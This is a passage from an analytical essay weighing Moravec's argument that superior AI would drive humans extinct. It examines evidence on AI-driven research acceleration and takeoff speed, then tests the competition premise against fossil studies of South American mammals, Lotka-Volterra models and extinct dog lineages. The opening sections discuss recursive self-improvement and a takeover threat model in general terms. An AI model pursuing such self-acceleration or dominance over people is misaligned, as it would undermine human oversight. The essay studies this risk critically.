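Some direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

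Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In a research project on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents recovered 97 percent of the possible gain in performance, while two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

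Choosing what to do next remains harder. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the company's best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product and using its own product as the judge, and the results suggest that the models can usefully assist researchers more than that they can direct research independently. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

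Anthropic expects progress to continue anyway, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this work. The thousands of small insights that Hanson described thus become an argument for acceleration. Yet Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law, as human code review has become a bottleneck there. It also accepts that shortages of chips or energy could hold AI back, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

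Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, try to quantify the whole loop. They ask whether progress would accelerate if human labor, training compute and the other outside inputs stayed fixed, which in the simple equation means p above 1. Their key quantity is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they assume research effort has too. On those figures, 1 percent more research effort eventually raises efficiency by about 1 percent. That gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests. For the loop to keep accelerating, those 0.065 points must in turn raise research effort by more than 1 percent, which is equivalent to more than about 15 percent per full point.

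The available evidence suggests that each point raises productivity by less than 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If the research staff's estimate of a fourfold gain were correct, and AI had given no benefit at the start, each point would have raised productivity by about 9 percent. To average 15 percent, the 16 points would have had to produce more than a ninefold gain. The paper therefore finds the feedback loops "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger.

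Changing one input can reverse the result of this rough calculation. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all the stages of making a model are included. Replacing only the threefold figure with this one lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which a gain of 9 percent would pass. In the other direction, the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration very loose and wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

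An accelerating loop might still not produce a superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. AI could improve quickly in programming, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, while its judgment improves slowly in fields where answers are harder to check. Better algorithms might also be of little use without larger training runs, in which case a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration even if AI kept finding better algorithms.

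The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) takes the doubts further in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, written after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts on October 6. He accepts that AI will increasingly outperform people on traditional tests of intelligence, and that some systems improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train its underlying language model. But he argues that improving components under human direction is radically different from a process that keeps itself going. He compares this gap with chemists' failure to build a living cell from molecules they can already make. He also asks what objective could have led an optimizing machine to calculus or quantum mechanics.

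Klainerman is right that nobody has demonstrated a self-sustaining acceleration. The comparison with the cell is less convincing, because chemists have no working cell of their own making to improve, whereas AI companies already have a process that produces better models. The open question is how much of the human work in that process machines can take over. His challenge about new concepts is more serious, because a process of small improvements could stall when it needs a new idea. Anthropic concedes that major advances like the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and that AI might need another.

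### A slow takeoff with a long lag

A fast takeoff would be enough to create a large gap between AI and people. If AI went from human ability to superintelligence in six months, enhancements that take years could not help people keep up during that time, whatever the value of p. The evidence from 2026 neither establishes nor rules out such a takeoff.

A slow takeoff can produce the same gap, because the gap depends on the ratio of the lag, L, to the doubling time, D. Ten doublings within the lag produce a factor of about 1,000, whether AI doubles every year with a lag of ten years or every five years with a lag of fifty. In the second case, AI would improve so gradually that people might well get used to it, as Hillis predicted, but they would still be behind by the same factor.

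Change could also be rapid without an explosion in software. Better AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the algorithmic one. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that such loops might transform society over five to 20 years rather than a few months, and that the case for an acceleration is stronger than most people realize.

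*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, predicts a century of technological progress within a decade once AI can do the work of human researchers. Each year, companies' stock of chips grows about 2.5-fold and each copy of an AI system becomes about 10 times cheaper to run, so they can run more copies. Together these trends would multiply AI research effort by about 25 a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. Discoveries would increase more slowly than research effort, because drug trials and particle physics need slow or expensive experiments. Human decisions would hardly speed up. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev.

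Premise 1 is therefore stronger than the argument needs. The argument requires only that AI doubles its ability many times within the period by which human enhancement lags behind. If growth stops early, followers can eventually reach the same level, provided they still have the freedom and resources to continue. People can try to narrow the gap by lengthening the doubling time D, as proposals to slow AI would, or by shortening the lag L. Halving L or doubling D reduces the gap to its square root. With a doubling every four months, cutting the lag from ten years to five would reduce the gap from a factor of a billion to about 33,000.

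## The South American mammals: what the fossils show

Even a gap of that size leads to extinction only if premise 3 is true, and Moravec's evidence for it was the fate of South America's mammals. Palaeontologists call the episode the Great American Biotic Interchange, when animals and plants moved between two continents that had long been apart. Specialists had already proposed Moravec's explanation, that northern mammals won because they were better competitors, by the 1970s, but research since 2020 has changed much of the story.

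### Two faunas and a land bridge

South America was still joined to Antarctica, and through it to Australia, when the Cenozoic era began 66 million years ago. It then spent more than 50 million years mostly isolated from other continents, according to *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited*, a chemical study of fossil mammals from Argentina. Monkeys and the ancestors of guinea pigs arrived from Africa. The native hoofed mammals, chiefly litopterns and notoungulates, were placentals with no living descendants. They lived alongside ground sloths, armadillos, and glyptodonts, which were armadillo relatives that could weigh more than a ton. The main mammalian predators were the sparassodonts, close relatives of marsupials.

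Marsupials and their relatives were a minority of South America's native mammals. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022) compiled a dataset of the continent's fossil mammals in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*. It contains 264 species of marsupials and their relatives, compared with 477 of native hoofed mammals, 397 of sloths, armadillos and their relatives, and 457 of rodents.

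O'Dea, Aguilera and colleagues (2016), in *Formation of the Isthmus of Panama*, reviewed the geological, fossil and molecular evidence and concluded that the land bridge emerged gradually and was complete only about 2.8 million years ago. Some animals crossed the water before then. Ground sloths reached North America about 9 million years ago, and a member of the raccoon family reached South America about 7.3 million years ago, according to *In the Wake of Invasion*, a study of South American rodents. After the bridge formed, horses, camels, elephant relatives, cats, dogs and bears went south, while more sloths, armadillos and porcupines went north.

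Newer studies date the start of the process earlier. *A 10 million year biogeographic holding pen* (2026), based on new fossils from Mexico, describes three phases. Northern mammals began to accumulate in Mexico 10 million years ago, some dispersed between 7 and 3 million years ago, and the well-known waves followed from about 2.8 million years ago. The lead author, Jack Tseng, told the Natural History Museum of Los Angeles County that the build-up in Mexico was much older than people had imagined.

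Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, collected 325 dispersal records, 245 of them for mammals, from 87 earlier studies. They found occasional crossings from 23 million years ago and continuous ones from about 15 million, with more as the climate cooled. The earliest date is doubtful because when a study gave only a geological period, the reviewers entered its beginning and end as separate records, and the Miocene epoch began 23 million years ago. The link with cooling is also hard to separate from the gradual emergence of land, since both increased toward the present. Their finding that mammals showed no clear preference for going south or north is more useful here.

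### Why more northern mammals ended up in the south

At first the exchange was roughly balanced. In the Pleistocene, the epoch that began 2.6 million years ago, it became lopsided. About half the mammals in South America were then of northern origin, while only about a tenth of those in North America had come from the south. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals drove the asymmetry of the Great American Biotic Interchange*, tested four explanations, which could all be true together:

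- Northern mammals moved south at a higher rate than southern mammals moved north.
- Northern immigrants gave rise to more new genera after they arrived.
- Native southern mammals died out at a higher rate.
- Both groups moved at the same rate, but the north had more genera to send.

Carrillo and his colleagues used 19,878 fossil finds, 16,859 from North America and 3,019 from South America. They took each genus's continent of origin to be the one where its larger group had lived more than 10 million years ago. Simply counting genera would have been misleading, because a genus living in Pleistocene North America was 3.75 times as likely to leave a known fossil in a given period as one in South America. They therefore estimated how often genera left fossils while they existed, and used that to estimate how long each probably existed before its first find and after its last. They repeated the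 analysis 100 times, each time giving every fossil a random date within its possible range, to see how much the uncertain dating affected the results.

The table gives their average estimates. Extinction is the expected number of extinctions per genus per million years among each continent's native mammals. Movement is the rate at which genera spread to the other continent.

| Period (million years ago) | Extinction in the north | Extinction in the south | Movement south | Movement north |
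|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Miocene (11.6–5.3) | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Pliocene (5.3–2.6) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Early and middle Pleistocene (2.6–0.126) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The plausible range for the Pliocene extinction rate is 0.24 to 0.40 in the south and 0.13 to 0.23 in the north, so the two ranges do not overlap. At the average rates, about 42 of every 100 southern genera would have lasted through the Pliocene, compared with about 62 in the north. New genera also appeared more slowly in the south, at a rate of 0.12 against 0.19. From the late Miocene to the Pliocene, the number of native genera fell by 52 percent in South America and 25 percent in North America.

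Carrillo and colleagues concluded that extinction in the south caused the imbalance. It left fewer southern genera to go north, so even an equal rate of movement produced fewer southern immigrants. In their Pleistocene counts for the larger mammal groups, southern mammals were almost as successful as northern ones at colonizing the other continent, relative to their number of native genera. The north had about 194 native genera, and the south had 62 immigrant genera from the north, equivalent to 32 percent of the northern number. The south had about 65 native genera, and the north had 19 immigrant genera from the south, equivalent to 29 percent.

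The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. In the Pliocene, immigrants in South America produced new genera at an estimated rate of 0.65, more than double the 0.30 for immigrants in North America. But there were so few immigrants that the plausible ranges overlap widely (0.23 to 1.12 and 0 to 0.72). The study therefore found no reliable difference, but it did not show that the rates were equal. For the Pleistocene, when the imbalance arose, the averages are much closer, at 0.32 and 0.27.

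Northern origin did not give mammals a general advantage in South America. Even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and camels, had about 10 more immigrant genera there than expected if immigrants had been drawn at random from the northern fauna. Carnivora, the order of cats, dogs, bears and raccoons, had about 6 more. Northern rodents had about 10 fewer, though some may be missing from the record because few well-sampled fossil sites are in the Andes, where these rodents are most diverse today.

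None of this explains why the southern mammals died. Extinction in the south peaked in the Pliocene, when very few northern genera had arrived. Once they came in large numbers, southern natives were dying out no faster than northern ones. This timing makes it hard to argue, as a supporter of Moravec might, that superior competitors caused the high rate of extinction among natives.

The periods in the study are too long to date the losses precisely, but the Pampas, the Argentine plains that supply most of the Pliocene fossils, provide a local clue. About 3.3 million years ago, 37 percent of the genera and 53 percent of the species there disappeared. The extinction appears in the rock just above a layer with traces of a meteorite impact, at a time when the region was becoming cooler and drier. It came about half a million years before the date O'Dea and colleagues give for the completion of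 the isthmus.

In an interview, *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo said that his results change the usual story that southern mammals were simply less competitive, which he called "an oversimplified version of what happened." He thought that several causes had probably combined, including the climate, more effective predators, and parasites or diseases brought by early immigrants. In a later summary for TheScienceBreaker, *The puzzling history of South American mammals*, he called the cause of the extinctions an open question.

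His co-author Søren Faurby gave the northern animals a larger role. In the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute's *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals when Americas collided evident today*, he suggested that the arrival of Carnivora might have been one of the causes. Carnivora appear to have been more efficient than marsupial predators, perhaps because they had more specialized teeth or larger brains. Southern hoofed mammals had never lived with such predators, whereas deer and camels had evolved alongside them. Carrillo and colleagues find this explanation more plausible than the older idea that northern plant-eaters outcompeted southern ones for food.

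If Faurby is right, more capable newcomers did harm the natives, but by eating them. However, cats and dogs seem to have reached South America only about 3 million years ago, so they were there for at most the last few hundred thousand years of the Pliocene, which lasted 2.7 million years. They could have wiped out groups that were already weakened, but they can hardly have caused the earlier losses.

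### The marsupial-like predators

The sparassodonts are the best test of Moravec's claim, because they were close relatives of marsupials and the northern Carnivora later lived much as they had. Sparassodonts ranged from 250 grams to more than 200 kilograms. Some resembled foxes, and *Thylacosmilus atrox*, which weighed about 120 kilograms, had saber teeth like those of the northern cat *Smilodon*. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, among others, thought that placental predators had outcompeted the sparassodonts.

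Tarquini and colleagues used 157 finds of 66 sparassodont species to estimate when each species arose and died out. From about 17 million years ago until the group disappeared, extinctions outnumbered new species. Placental carnivores arrived about 10 million years after this decline began, and the sparassodonts' extinction rate did not rise at that point. These first arrivals belonged to the raccoon family and ate a mixed diet, so they did not compete much with specialized meat-eaters. Weasels, dogs and cats came only after the last sparassodonts died out around 3 million years ago.

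Dates based on first and last fossils are always a little off. The last sparassodont almost certainly lived later than the last known fossil, and the first cat arrived earlier than the first known fossil cat, so the two groups may have met briefly. But even if they overlapped for a few hundred thousand years, sparassodonts had already been declining for some 14 million years, so cats could not have started the decline.

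To look for other causes, Tarquini and colleagues compared the sparassodonts' rates with the climate, the height of the Andes and the diversity of other animals. They found no significant link with Carnivora, carnivorous opossums or the large flightless "terror birds". Sparassodonts did worse when there were fewer kinds of prey and when carbon dioxide in the air was low, which is associated with cooler climates. The rising Andes also made much of the continent drier.

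The evidence for particular environmental causes is weaker than the evidence against competition. The researchers ran the comparison twice, once counting finds by site and layer and once counting individual fossils. Temperature and sea level mattered only in the first version, and the height of the Andes only in the second. Most of these links barely passed the threshold for a real effect. The researchers also acknowledge that prey and predators might have declined together because both needed warm conditions. The lack of a link with Carnivora is better supported because the order of events also counts against competition. Francisco Prevosti, one of the three researchers, had questioned the competition theory in 2013 after comparing how much the two groups overlapped in time and in their ways of life.

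*No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile, 2024) compares the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* and two species of *Smilodon* lived. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), *Thylacosmilus* scored 0.1 with *Smilodon populator* and 0.34 with *Smilodon fatalis*. An overlap of 0.34 could in principle allow competition, but *Thylacosmilus* lived in Argentina, where nobody has found *Smilodon fatalis*. The scores are based on only 12 fossils of *Thylacosmilus*, 10 of *Smilodon fatalis* and 6 of *Smilodon populator*, so they add a little to the earlier evidence but are not conclusive on their own.

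Placental carnivores became more diverse in South America than sparassodonts had ever been, and they may well have been better predators. But they took over a role that was already largely vacant. Because the fossils are only coarsely dated, this looks much like placentals driving the sparassodonts out.

### Checking Moravec's account

Moravec was right that water separated the continents ten million years ago, but wrong that marsupials populated South America as they do Australia today. The continent had small marsupials that lived somewhat like rats, but it also had plenty of real rodents. *Thylacosmilus* could be called a pouched tiger if close relatives of marsupials count. There was no pouched deer, and the animals that lived like deer were placental litopterns and their relatives.

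This error also undermines Moravec's explanation that the northern mammals owed their success to being placental. Many of the southern mammals that died out were placentals too, so the difference between placentals and marsupials cannot account for their extinction. The difference may still have mattered for the sparassodonts. Tarquini and colleagues point out that living marsupials depend heavily on a steady supply of food while suckling their young, and that they produce body heat differently from placentals. They suggest that similar limits made sparassodonts vulnerable to a colder, drier climate. If so, a placental metabolism would have been an advantage in that climate even with no placental rivals on the continent.

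"Only a few thousand years" is the least accurate part of the account. The exchange and the losses both took millions of years. Several of the best-known southern giants, including *Toxodon*, a notoungulate, and *Macrauchenia*, a litoptern, were still alive more than 2.7 million years after the isthmus was complete. They died out between about 12,900 and 11,700 years ago, according to *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models in South American Pleistocene*. That extinction fits Moravec's timescale, but researchers attribute it to human activity, climate change or both. *Notiomastodon*, an elephant relative of northern ancestry, disappeared in the same period.

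As for "almost all", many marsupials and their relatives did die out, including every sparassodont. But opossums survived and spread into North America, as did armadillos and porcupines, which are placentals. South America still has its monkeys, sloths, anteaters and guinea pigs. Carrillo and colleagues estimate that 45 percent of its living mammal genera descend from northern immigrants, while *In the Wake of Invasion* puts the share above half. Either way, a large part of the old fauna survives.

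Moravec's example still offers some support after these corrections. The number of native genera in South America fell by about half before and around the time the continents joined, and new predators or diseases may have contributed. Northern lineages also gained a large and lasting share of the continent. But premise 3 requires extinction through the loss of resources to a competitor. The sparassodonts died out, but the predators that could have taken their prey seem to have arrived too late to be the cause. For the southern plant-eaters, the leading suggestion that blames the newcomers is predation rather than competition for resources.

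Most of the evidence comes from the temperate lowlands of the south, so more fossils from the tropics could change this picture. Carrillo does not know whether the Pliocene losses extended to the whole continent. In Panama, where the two faunas met, 5 percent of the mammals in an early Miocene fossil fauna were of southern origin, compared with 57 percent of the mammals there today.

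## Whether better competitors eliminate worse ones

Moravec's example from the Interchange does not fit his rule, but the rule might still hold elsewhere. Ecologists have a precise version of it, called *competitive exclusion*. As Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues put it, species with identical niches cannot coexist indefinitely, because resources are limited. But few species have identical niches, and a simple model shows how much that matters.

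### Two species in one habitat

The model appeared in the 1920s and carries the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. It describes two species that share a habitat:

dN1/dt = r1·N1·(1 − (N1 + α12·N2)/K1)

dN2/dt = r2·N2·(1 − (N2 + α21·N1)/K2)

- N1 and N2 are the numbers of individuals of species 1 and species 2, and dN1/dt and dN2/dt are the speeds at which those numbers change.
- r1 and r2 are the rates at which each species grows when it is rare and has no competitor.
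- K1 and K2 are the carrying capacities, the numbers that the habitat can support when the other species is absent.
- α12 is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, and α21 is the effect of one individual of species 1 on species 2.

These effects are measured in individuals of the affected species. LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation* explains that if α12 is 2, each member of species 2 holds species 1 back as much as two members of species 1 would. If α12 is 1/2, each member of species 2 has half the effect of one member of species 1.

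To find out whether species 1 can survive, suppose only a few of its individuals are left while species 2 fills the habitat. N1 is then close to 0 and N2 equals K2, so species 1 grows at a rate of r1·(1 − α12·K2/K1) per individual. This is positive only if α12 is below K1/K2. By the same reasoning, species 2 can recover from low numbers only if α21 is below K2/K1. The two species coexist when both conditions hold. According to LibreTexts, many textbooks instead give an incorrect test, that each species must inhibit itself more than it inhibits the other.

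Suppose species 1 is the weaker one, with K1 = 100, K2 = 1,000 and α21 = 0.5. Species 2 survives because α21 is far below K2/K1, which is 10. Species 1 survives only if α12 is below K1/K2, which is 0.1. Its population then settles at (K1 − α12·K2)/(1 − α12·α21). *Graphical Analysis of Lotka-Volterra Competition Model*, a university exercise with solutions, derives this formula from the equations.

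| α12 | Final number of species 1 | Final number of species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 950 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 974 |
| 0.09 | 10 | 995 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 |

At α12 = 0.05, the 974 competitors limit species 1 as much as about 49 more of its own members would, which leaves room for 51. At α12 = 0.2, a full population of competitors limits species 1 as much as 200 of its own members would. The habitat supports only 100, so species 1 disappears.

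The outcome therefore depends on how much the two species' resources overlap, as well as on how strong the species are. If they overlap completely and each individual needs the same amount, both coefficients are 1, and a species with a carrying capacity of 101 eventually eliminates one with a carrying capacity of 100. Moravec's claim that a slight advantage was enough fits only cases close to this one. With little overlap, a species can survive beside a competitor ten or more times as numerous.

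But the limit K1/K2 shrinks as K2 grows. If K2 were 100,000 instead of 1,000, species 1 would need an α12 below 0.001 to survive. A competitor with a very large population can thus eliminate a species with a small one while using only a tiny part of what that species lives on. A competitor that eats ten times as much per head also has ten times the effect at the same overlap.

The growth rates r1 and r2 appear in neither condition. When the two species can coexist, faster growth by one changes how soon they reach their final numbers, but not the numbers themselves.

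The model's assumptions include constant coefficients and carrying capacities, no migration and no genetic differences, according to lecture slides from the University of Northern British Columbia. But real animals can move away, and species can evolve to use food that their competitors ignore.

Ecologists also use "better" in a narrow sense. David Tilman, an ecologist, proposed that when several species depend on one scarce resource, the species that can survive on the least of it outcompetes the others. Laboratory experiments with plankton often turn out this way, although two species can coexist if nitrogen limits one and phosphorus limits the other. A better competitor in this sense need not be faster, stronger or more intelligent.

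### Clams and brachiopods

Brachiopods are sea animals with two shells, and they look similar to clams. They were very common on the sea floor before the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, and clams became much more diverse afterwards. The naturalist Louis Agassiz took the brachiopods' decline and the clams' rise as a sign that clams were superior, and textbooks long used the pair as their standard example of one group gradually outcompeting and replacing another.

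Gould and Calloway (1980), in *Clams and brachiopods*, counted clam and brachiopod genera and plotted the periods before and after the Permian extinction separately. Within each period, the two counts tended to rise and fall together, with clams increasing overall and brachiopods maintaining their numbers. The apparent replacement of brachiopods by clams came from the extinction, which devastated the brachiopods but did relatively little harm to the clams, so the two groups started the next period at different levels.

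A made-up example shows how a single disaster can look like a long contest. Suppose that group A has 100, 110 and 120 genera in three successive periods, while group B has 20, 25 and 30. In the three periods after a mass extinction, A has 30, 32 and 34, while B has 28, 45 and 60. Both groups grow before and after the extinction, yet the correlation between them over all six periods is about −0.65. Someone who looked only at that correlation might conclude that B had been displacing A throughout.

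The case for competition had a sound basis in the animals' biology. Steele-Petrovic, in *The physiological differences between articulate brachiopods and filter-feeding bivalves*, argued that brachiopods and clams overlapped greatly in their needs for food and space, and that clams had considerably more energy for reproduction relative to their weight. In the model, a large overlap and a clear advantage should lead to exclusion. Yet the brachiopods held their own as long as there was no mass extinction, and some species are still alive today. Either the overlap was smaller than it seemed, or predators and storms kept both groups too scarce to run short of food and space.

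Gould and Calloway accepted that competition may decide what happens in local populations, but thought that different responses to mass extinctions could determine the fate of large groups. They also warned that the two groups may appear to rise and fall together partly because periods that left more rock yield more fossils of every kind. This possible bias weakens their evidence that the groups prospered together, but not their point that one event accounts for most of the switch.

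### What would count as displacement

When one group's diversity falls as another's rises, there are several possible explanations. Packham (2015), in *The role of species competition in biodiversity*, distinguishes two of them. In *active displacement*, a growing group takes limited resources and so causes another group to decline. In *passive replacement*, an established group keeps a potential competitor from diversifying, and the competitor spreads only after the established group has declined for some other reason. The usual example is the spread of mammals after a meteorite impact ended the dinosaurs' dominance. A change of climate can also harm one group and help another, even if the two never interact.

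Two unrelated quantities can also correlate strongly if one rises steadily over a century while the other falls. The statistician Udny Yule wrote about such "nonsense-correlations" in 1926. Gould and Calloway, who cite his paper, dealt with the problem by measuring how far each group departed from its own trend within each phase. Those departures also tended to rise and fall together, which is the opposite of what displacement would produce.

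The explanations do make different predictions, which fossils can sometimes test:

| Explanation | Order of events | Where the newcomer never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Active displacement | The newcomer spreads, then the older group declines | The older group survives |
| Passive replacement | The older group declines, then the newcomer spreads | The older group declines anyway |
| Change of climate | Both groups change when the climate does | The older group declines wherever the climate changed |

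Timing and geography are still not enough without evidence that the two groups ate similar food. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, a study of fossil dogs, argues that overlapping patterns of diversity cannot establish competition on their own. Researchers also need to find similar bodies and teeth, which would suggest a similar diet. In a convincing case, the newcomers would arrive before the older group declined, live in the same places and eat the same prey, and the older group's extinction rate would rise with the number of newcomers even after researchers had accounted for climate.

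### How often replacement fits competition

A single case could be an exception in either direction, so it helps to look at many. In *Replacement events among tetrapods*, Benton and Storrs examined many replacements among the four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants, which include amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They complained that earlier writers had relied on expectations of progress to explain large replacements instead of testing them with numbers, and added that others had been just as keen to find explanations without competition.

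In *On the nonprevalence of competitive replacement in the evolution of tetrapods* (1996), Michael Benton, a palaeontologist at the University of Bristol, plotted when each tetrapod family existed and sorted the families by habitat, diet and region. If superior families had regularly pushed out older ones, the plots should often show a new family rising as another with the same way of life declined in the same region. The results did not support competitive replacement as a general account of tetrapod history.

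This result counts heavily against a rule that is supposed to hold almost without exception, because the test was likely to exaggerate the role of competition. It counted pairs in which a new family rose as an older one fell, even though, for the reasons given above, the new family may not have displaced the older one. However, a family can contain dozens of species, and a study of families would not detect one species of mouse eliminating another in the same family.

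Benton proposes instead that new groups mostly succeed by living in new ways. When vertebrates began to fly or eat grass, they used resources that few or no vertebrates had used before. In *How did life become so diverse?*, Benton and Emerson argue that there are too many unexplored ways of living for diversity to settle into a simple balance, and that ecological limits are unlikely to operate on a global scale.

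Other evidence suggests that land animals had less room to expand. In *Near-Stasis in the Long-Term Diversification of Mesozoic Tetrapods*, Benson, Butler and colleagues corrected for uneven fossil sampling and found little long-term growth in the diversity of land vertebrates during the age of dinosaurs. If the total hardly grew, new groups must mostly have taken the place of old ones. But this doesn't show whether the new groups drove the old ones extinct or spread after they had died out for other reasons.

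### Turtles and the advantage of being there first

Roy (1996) describes a common view among palaeontologists that mass extinctions make replacements possible by reducing the established groups, called *incumbents*, and so giving others a chance to spread. On this view, a better competitor may have to wait a long time before it can replace them.

*Incumbent replacement* (Rosenzweig and McCord, 1991) works out the idea for turtles. Early turtles had straight necks and could not protect their heads. Later turtles could bend their necks to pull their heads into their shells, sideways in the southern continents and in an S-shaped curve in the north. These turtles replaced the straight-necked ones four or five times, each time in a different part of the world. The replacement happened as early as the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs, in Eurasia and as late as the Pleistocene in mainland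 Australia.

Luck is a poor explanation when the same design wins in region after region, and a defender of Moravec could fairly cite this as support. But Rosenzweig and McCord think the new turtles seldom drove old ones to extinction. In their view, straight-necked species occasionally died out for other reasons, and the new group was better at producing species to fill the gaps. Replacement could therefore go no faster than the old species died out. It took millions of years everywhere, and in North America much of it happened in a burst during and just after a mass extinction.

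Suppose that every million years a tenth of the remaining old species die out for reasons unrelated to the newcomers, and that newcomers replace them. About 35 percent of the old species remain after 10 million years, about 12 percent after 20 million, and about half of one percent after 50 million. The older group almost disappears even though the newcomers caused none of the extinctions.

This matters for premise 3 because a group of many species can die out simply by failing to produce new ones, while humanity is a single species that can survive without producing others. For humans, the relevant evidence is whether a competitor makes existing species die out sooner, and incumbent replacement can happen without a competitor having that effect.

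In the Lotka–Volterra equations, an established species can also keep out a competitor with a higher carrying capacity. Suppose that residents have a carrying capacity of 100 and newcomers one of 150, and that each resident limits the newcomers' growth as much as two newcomers would, perhaps because it already holds one of the best nesting sites. A hundred residents then have the effect of 200 newcomers in a habitat that supports only 150, so a small group of newcomers dies out. If a drought kills most of the residents, the newcomers can take over. If each newcomer limits the residents' growth as much as 1.5 residents would, the residents cannot return. Newcomers could also take over without a drought if they arrived in very large numbers, so incumbency protects best against competitors that start small and cannot build up their numbers elsewhere.

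### Dogs and cats in North America

The best fossil evidence for active displacement comes from the dog family. It appeared in North America about 40 million years ago and had three subfamilies: the Hesperocyoninae, the Borophaginae (sometimes called bone crushers) and the Caninae. Only the Caninae, which include wolves, foxes and domestic dogs, survive.

In 2015, Daniele Silvestro and three colleagues studied what happened to the others. According to *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages* (Alisson, 2015), they used about 1,500 fossil finds from 120 dog species and 744 from 115 species in five other families: cats, bears, bear-dogs and two groups of false saber-toothed cats. They estimated when each species arose and died out, then compared the dogs' rates of origin and extinction with climate, body size and the diversity of competitors.

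Competition affected the two extinct dog subfamilies, the Hesperocyoninae and the Borophaginae, more than climate or body size did. As similar carnivores became more diverse, both subfamilies produced fewer new species and lost existing ones faster. The Hesperocyoninae had a significantly higher extinction rate between 20 and 10 million years ago, when the Borophaginae were growing larger and becoming more like them. Cats arrived from Eurasia about 20 million years ago. The Borophaginae, which had some 30 to 40 species, then began to decline, and they died out about 4 million years ago.

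Cats appear to have reduced the survival of ancient dogs, but dogs had no such effect on cats, according to innovations-report's *Competition from the ancestors of cats drove the extinction of many species of ancient dogs*. The researchers suggest that cats were more efficient predators than most of the dogs that died out. This is close to premise 3, and a correlation with rising extinction is harder to explain by incumbency.

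The dogs that suffered from competition with cats were the ones that lived most like them. In Mental Floss' *Cats Helped Drive Some Early Dogs in North America to Extinction*, Silvestro said that several species of Borophaginae were built more like big cats than like dogs. They could turn their palms upward, which helps in seizing prey, and they probably hunted from ambush. Cats apparently did not harm the Caninae, and Silvestro's team think this is because the Caninae lived differently. Some Caninae species died out too, but others replaced them. Even the dogs that lost out competed with cats for about 15 million years.

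Two later studies weaken the case. *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory* dates the arrival of cats to about 10 million years ago, after a "cat gap" in which dogs were almost the only candidates for the role of large meat-eater. If that date is right, cats could still have harmed the Borophaginae but arrived too late to cause the heavy losses among the Hesperocyoninae.

In *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*, Graciotti, Porto and colleagues (2025) measured competition more directly than the 2015 study, which relied on the number of species alive at the same time. They also considered whether those species lived near one another and had similar body sizes, skulls and teeth. The data released with the study in 2026 cover 133 dog species. Competition slowed the appearance of new species early in the dogs' history,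 while the family was still expanding, but its intensity was not linked to extinction. Temperature was not linked to extinction or to the appearance of new species.

Tiago Quental, a biologist at the University of São Paulo, worked on both studies, so their different results do not come from rival groups of researchers. The later study measured competition only among dogs, so it casts doubt on the idea that one subfamily of dogs drove another to extinction, but the claim about cats still depends on the coarser method. Tarquini and colleagues found no sign that placental carnivores had harmed the sparassodonts, and concluded that researchers should test for competition instead of assuming it.

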